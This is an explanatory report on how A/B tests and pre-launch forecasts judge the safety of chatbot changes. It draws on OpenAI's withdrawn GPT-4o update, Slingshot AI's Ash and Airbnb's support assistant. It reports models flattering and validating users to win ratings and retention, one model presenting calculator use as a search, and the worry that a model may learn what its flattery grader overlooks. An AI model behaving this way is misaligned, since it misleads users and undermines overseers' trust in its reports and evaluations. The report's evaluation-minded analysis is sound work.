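The weakness of the before-and-after figure is that it also includes the effects of everything else that changed. If a bitter election adds one harmful exposure per user in the same weeks, the fall shrinks to 3.75, while the holdback estimate stays at 3. The two methods work best together. A change in the held-back users' own average can indicate spillover, provided nothing else changed it.

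When an AI product gets a new model, something else has usually changed too. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour across successive ChatGPT models. The rate of a given misbehaviour often varied more during one model's deployment than between that model and the next. OpenAI's updates to the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, may explain some of this variation. An analyst who compared one week before a launch with one week after could easily mistake this variation for an effect of the new model.

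The share of users who returned to Slingshot AI's app, Ash, the next day rose by 13.7% over a period when the company's A/B tests implied a gain of 13.2%. Zhu and colleagues don't treat this match as confirmation, because the 13.7% rise covers all users and the app was changing in other ways.

More detailed data can help explain a rise in engagement after launch. Zheng and Zhao suggest checking which items gained exposure as the treatment share grew, whether people stayed satisfied with those items, and whether exposure spread beyond the most popular ones. If the extra engagement came from items that the new version had barely changed, adaptation to the new version probably didn't cause it.

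### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update is the best-documented case of an A/B test that supported a harmful change to a chatbot's manner. The update combined several changes, including better use of memory and fresher data. It added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal, a score that training pushes the model to increase. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI concluded that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

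Automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in the A/B test seemed to like it, but some of OpenAI's expert testers felt its behaviour was "slightly off". OpenAI had no pre-launch evaluation for flattery, so it had to weigh the testers' impressions against the favourable test results, and it chose to launch.

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was behaving badly, so it changed the system prompt late that night to limit the damage. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

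Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, report that the company tested several candidate versions on users and that one known internally as "HH" clearly won. Users preferred its responses and were more likely to return to it daily. The Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH was too eager to prolong conversations and validate the user.

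The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told the Times that the Model Behavior team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If the employees are right, the company had a more specific warning than its own account suggests.

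The test failed because its metrics didn't track flattery and OpenAI gave too much weight to immediate reactions. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company acknowledged that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Such changes are worth taking seriously, because in the trial of warmer and colder chatbots described earlier, much of the warm models' early appeal faded within a month.

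Using thumbs-up ratings in both training and testing made the problem worse, because a model trained to earn them will tend to earn more in a test, whether or not it has become more useful.

OpenAI did not report any interference between the test groups, so assigning whole groups of users together or switching everyone back and forth would not have fixed the problem. Either design could have perfectly measured the effect on ratings and on whether users came back each day, and still favoured HH.

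According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI rolled back to a version from late March called "GG", which its chief executive, Sam Altman, had also described as too sycophantic. OpenAI didn't go back further because it didn't want to lose GG's gains in science, mathematics and coding. This is a good reason to set harm limits at a fixed level. If each version only has to be about as flattering as the last, a series of small increases in flattery can pass every test.

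### What OpenAI has changed since

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat problems with deception or personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B results look good. It also planned an early-testing phase for volunteers in some cases. It said it would improve its A/B tests, but didn't explain how.

By August 2025 OpenAI was measuring flattery directly. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the flattery score on a fixed set of conversations fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model. In early A/B tests, the share of flattering replies in a random sample was 69% lower for free users and 75% lower for paying ones. The HH test lacked this kind of measurement. However, OpenAI also used a flattery score as a reward in training. If the same grader produced both the reward and the reported results, the model may partly have learned what that grader overlooks,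 so human ratings would be a useful check.

OpenAI created its test conversations for unhealthy emotional dependence after the August model had launched. *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the share of acceptable responses in these conversations rose from 50.7% for the August model to 97.6% for the October one. The improvement is probably real but smaller in everyday use, because OpenAI built the set around cases that its existing models handled badly, which put the older model at a disadvantage.

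Pressure to increase use also continued. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo with a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

Before launching a model, OpenAI can forecast how often it will give bad replies, then check the forecast after launch. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how the company takes recent conversations, removes the old model's last reply and has the new model write another, after which graders count the bad replies. Across several launches, the typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. The method can't measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages.

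For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues found that the forecasts were no more accurate on average than assuming every rate would stay the same. They were more useful when a rate changed a lot. Across the launches studied, the method predicted the direction of change for 12 of the 13 comparable rates that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's older tests. The worst GPT-5.4 forecast, for how often the model would use its browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search, was too low by a factor of 21.

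Williams and colleagues also found that changes in what people asked caused less error than the unrealistic simulation did. Without the simulation errors, the largest GPT-5.4 error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This result is mildly reassuring about adaptation between similar models, but the method replays one reply at a time, so it can't show a user growing dependent over several weeks.

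OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports testing the model on difficult conversations drawn from real use and monitoring the same categories after launch. The tests for users under 18 cover emotional reliance. New models also have to pass alignment evaluations before staff can use them internally.

### Making safety a condition of a retention gain

When Slingshot AI tested changes to Ash, it excluded any version that did worse on safety or flattery, the kind of rule that could have stopped HH. In each of eight cycles, an AI system studied recent conversations and proposed new system prompts. Clinicians reviewed the proposals, and the company ran one to three of them in an A/B test of about 48 hours. If a version handled crises badly during the test, software could roll it back automatically. Among the versions that were not excluded, the company launched the one with the largest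 gain in next-day retention, the share of users who returned the following day.

The rule changed the outcome in the fourth cycle:

| Version | Safety violations | Flattering messages |
|---|---|---|
| Current version | 0.018% | 2.72% |
| Conversational brevity | 0.010% | 13.78% |
| Affirm what is | 0.025% | 2.16% |
| Depth pacing and jargon ban (launched) | 0.014% | 2.41% |

The version meant to be brief was five times as flattering as the current version. A safety check alone would not have stopped its launch, because it had an acceptable retention result and the fewest safety violations.

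Flattery and retention don't always rise together. A later change called "Honest over agreeable" raised next-day retention by 5.1%. Across the eight cycles, only this gain and one other were clear by themselves.

Multiplying the measured gains together gives a total rise in retention of 29.4%, but Zhu and colleagues put the real figure at 13.2%, with a 95% interval from 4.4% to 22.7%. The version that wins a noisy contest has usually been lucky as well as good, a problem known as the winner's curse. To correct for it, they pull each result towards the average of all 19 versions tested:

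$$\text{corrected gain} = \mu + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + s^2}\,(y - \mu).$$

Here $y$ is the measured gain, $s$ is its standard error, $\mu$ is the average gain of all versions (1.02%), and $\tau$ is the spread of their true effects (1.88%). In the last cycle, the measured gain was 6.53% with a standard error of 3.07%. These values give a fraction of 0.27 and a corrected gain of about 2.5%.

The total still depends on the gains lasting and adding up. If part of each gain came from novelty, multiplying them would count that part repeatedly. Keeping a holdback group on the original prompt could have settled this. The company understandably objected to keeping people on a worse version, but five of the seven versions it launched had no clear advantage at launch.

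It is also debatable whether higher retention is good for users of a mental-health chatbot. Zhu and colleagues point out that heavier users of Ash show more improvement on a depression questionnaire. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in research on ChatGPT by OpenAI and MIT, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Both findings are correlations, and people's health may affect how much they use a chatbot. A two-day test can't show how heavier use of Ash affects people's health.

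### One assistant measured at 5% and again later

Airbnb set fixed limits before replacing its customer-support assistant (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration*). Among other requirements, at most 1% of responses could be bad, at least 90% had to be correct, and nine turns in ten had to get a response within 10 seconds. The company first replayed real requests through the new assistant without showing anyone its answers. It then tried the assistant on a little live traffic and expanded by region and language, keeping the old system ready. One development version passed the checks for correctness and for grounding in source material but failed a risk check, so Airbnb held that version back from expansion.

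At the 5% stage, which had 1,328 control users and 1,346 treated users, the share of people who solved their problem without human help was 5.1 percentage points higher with the new assistant. Over the full test, which had about 139,000 sessions in each group, the gain was 1.77 points in English and 1.80 in Spanish and French.

The drop in the estimated gain from 5.1 points to 1.8 may be noise, and it is no evidence that interference or adaptation shrank the benefit as the assistant spread. The first estimate had a 95% interval from −2 to 12, which easily includes 1.8. The later analysis also counted sessions instead of users. Even without that difference, the 5% stage would have needed about nine times as many users to reliably distinguish a 5.1-point gain from a 1.8-point one.

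The risk results need similar caution. Automated classifiers flagged refund and cancellation risks in 7.6% of the old assistant's turns and 8.4% of the new one's responses. Zhao and colleagues found no statistically reliable increase, and they rightly add that this doesn't prove the two are equally safe. If the two samples are independent, the 95% interval for the difference is about −0.7 to 2.3 percentage points, so the new assistant could have raised this risk by almost a third.

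### Checking a claim that a test showed a change to be safe

Someone judging such a claim, whether a regulator, a journalist or a business customer, can ask the company these questions:

1. Which harm did you measure? Higher ratings and more frequent use aren't evidence of safety, and HH had both.
2. Did you set the harm limits before seeing the results, and at a fixed level? A comparison with the current version is weak evidence if that version is already harmful.
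3. How large an increase in harm could the test have missed? Ask for the confidence interval and the number of users, especially for rare harms.
4. How could treated users affect control users? If they share workspaces, markets, content or a model that keeps learning, ask what the design did about it and what share of users had the change.
5. How long did each person use the new version? Two days is too short to detect dependence, and it gives users little time to learn how to get round a safeguard.
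6. Could content producers respond? If so, ask whether most of their audience had the change, and for how long.
7. Who left, and what happened to them? The results should cover everyone originally assigned, and the company should have looked for harm that moved to other products.
8. How many versions did you test? If the company reports only the winner, its measured benefit is probably too high.
9. Did anyone who read the conversations object, and could they stop the launch?
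10. What have you measured since launch? A holdback result needs a second source of evidence about spillover, and a before-and-after result needs an account of what else changed.
11. What result would make you roll the change back, and is the version you would return to any safer?
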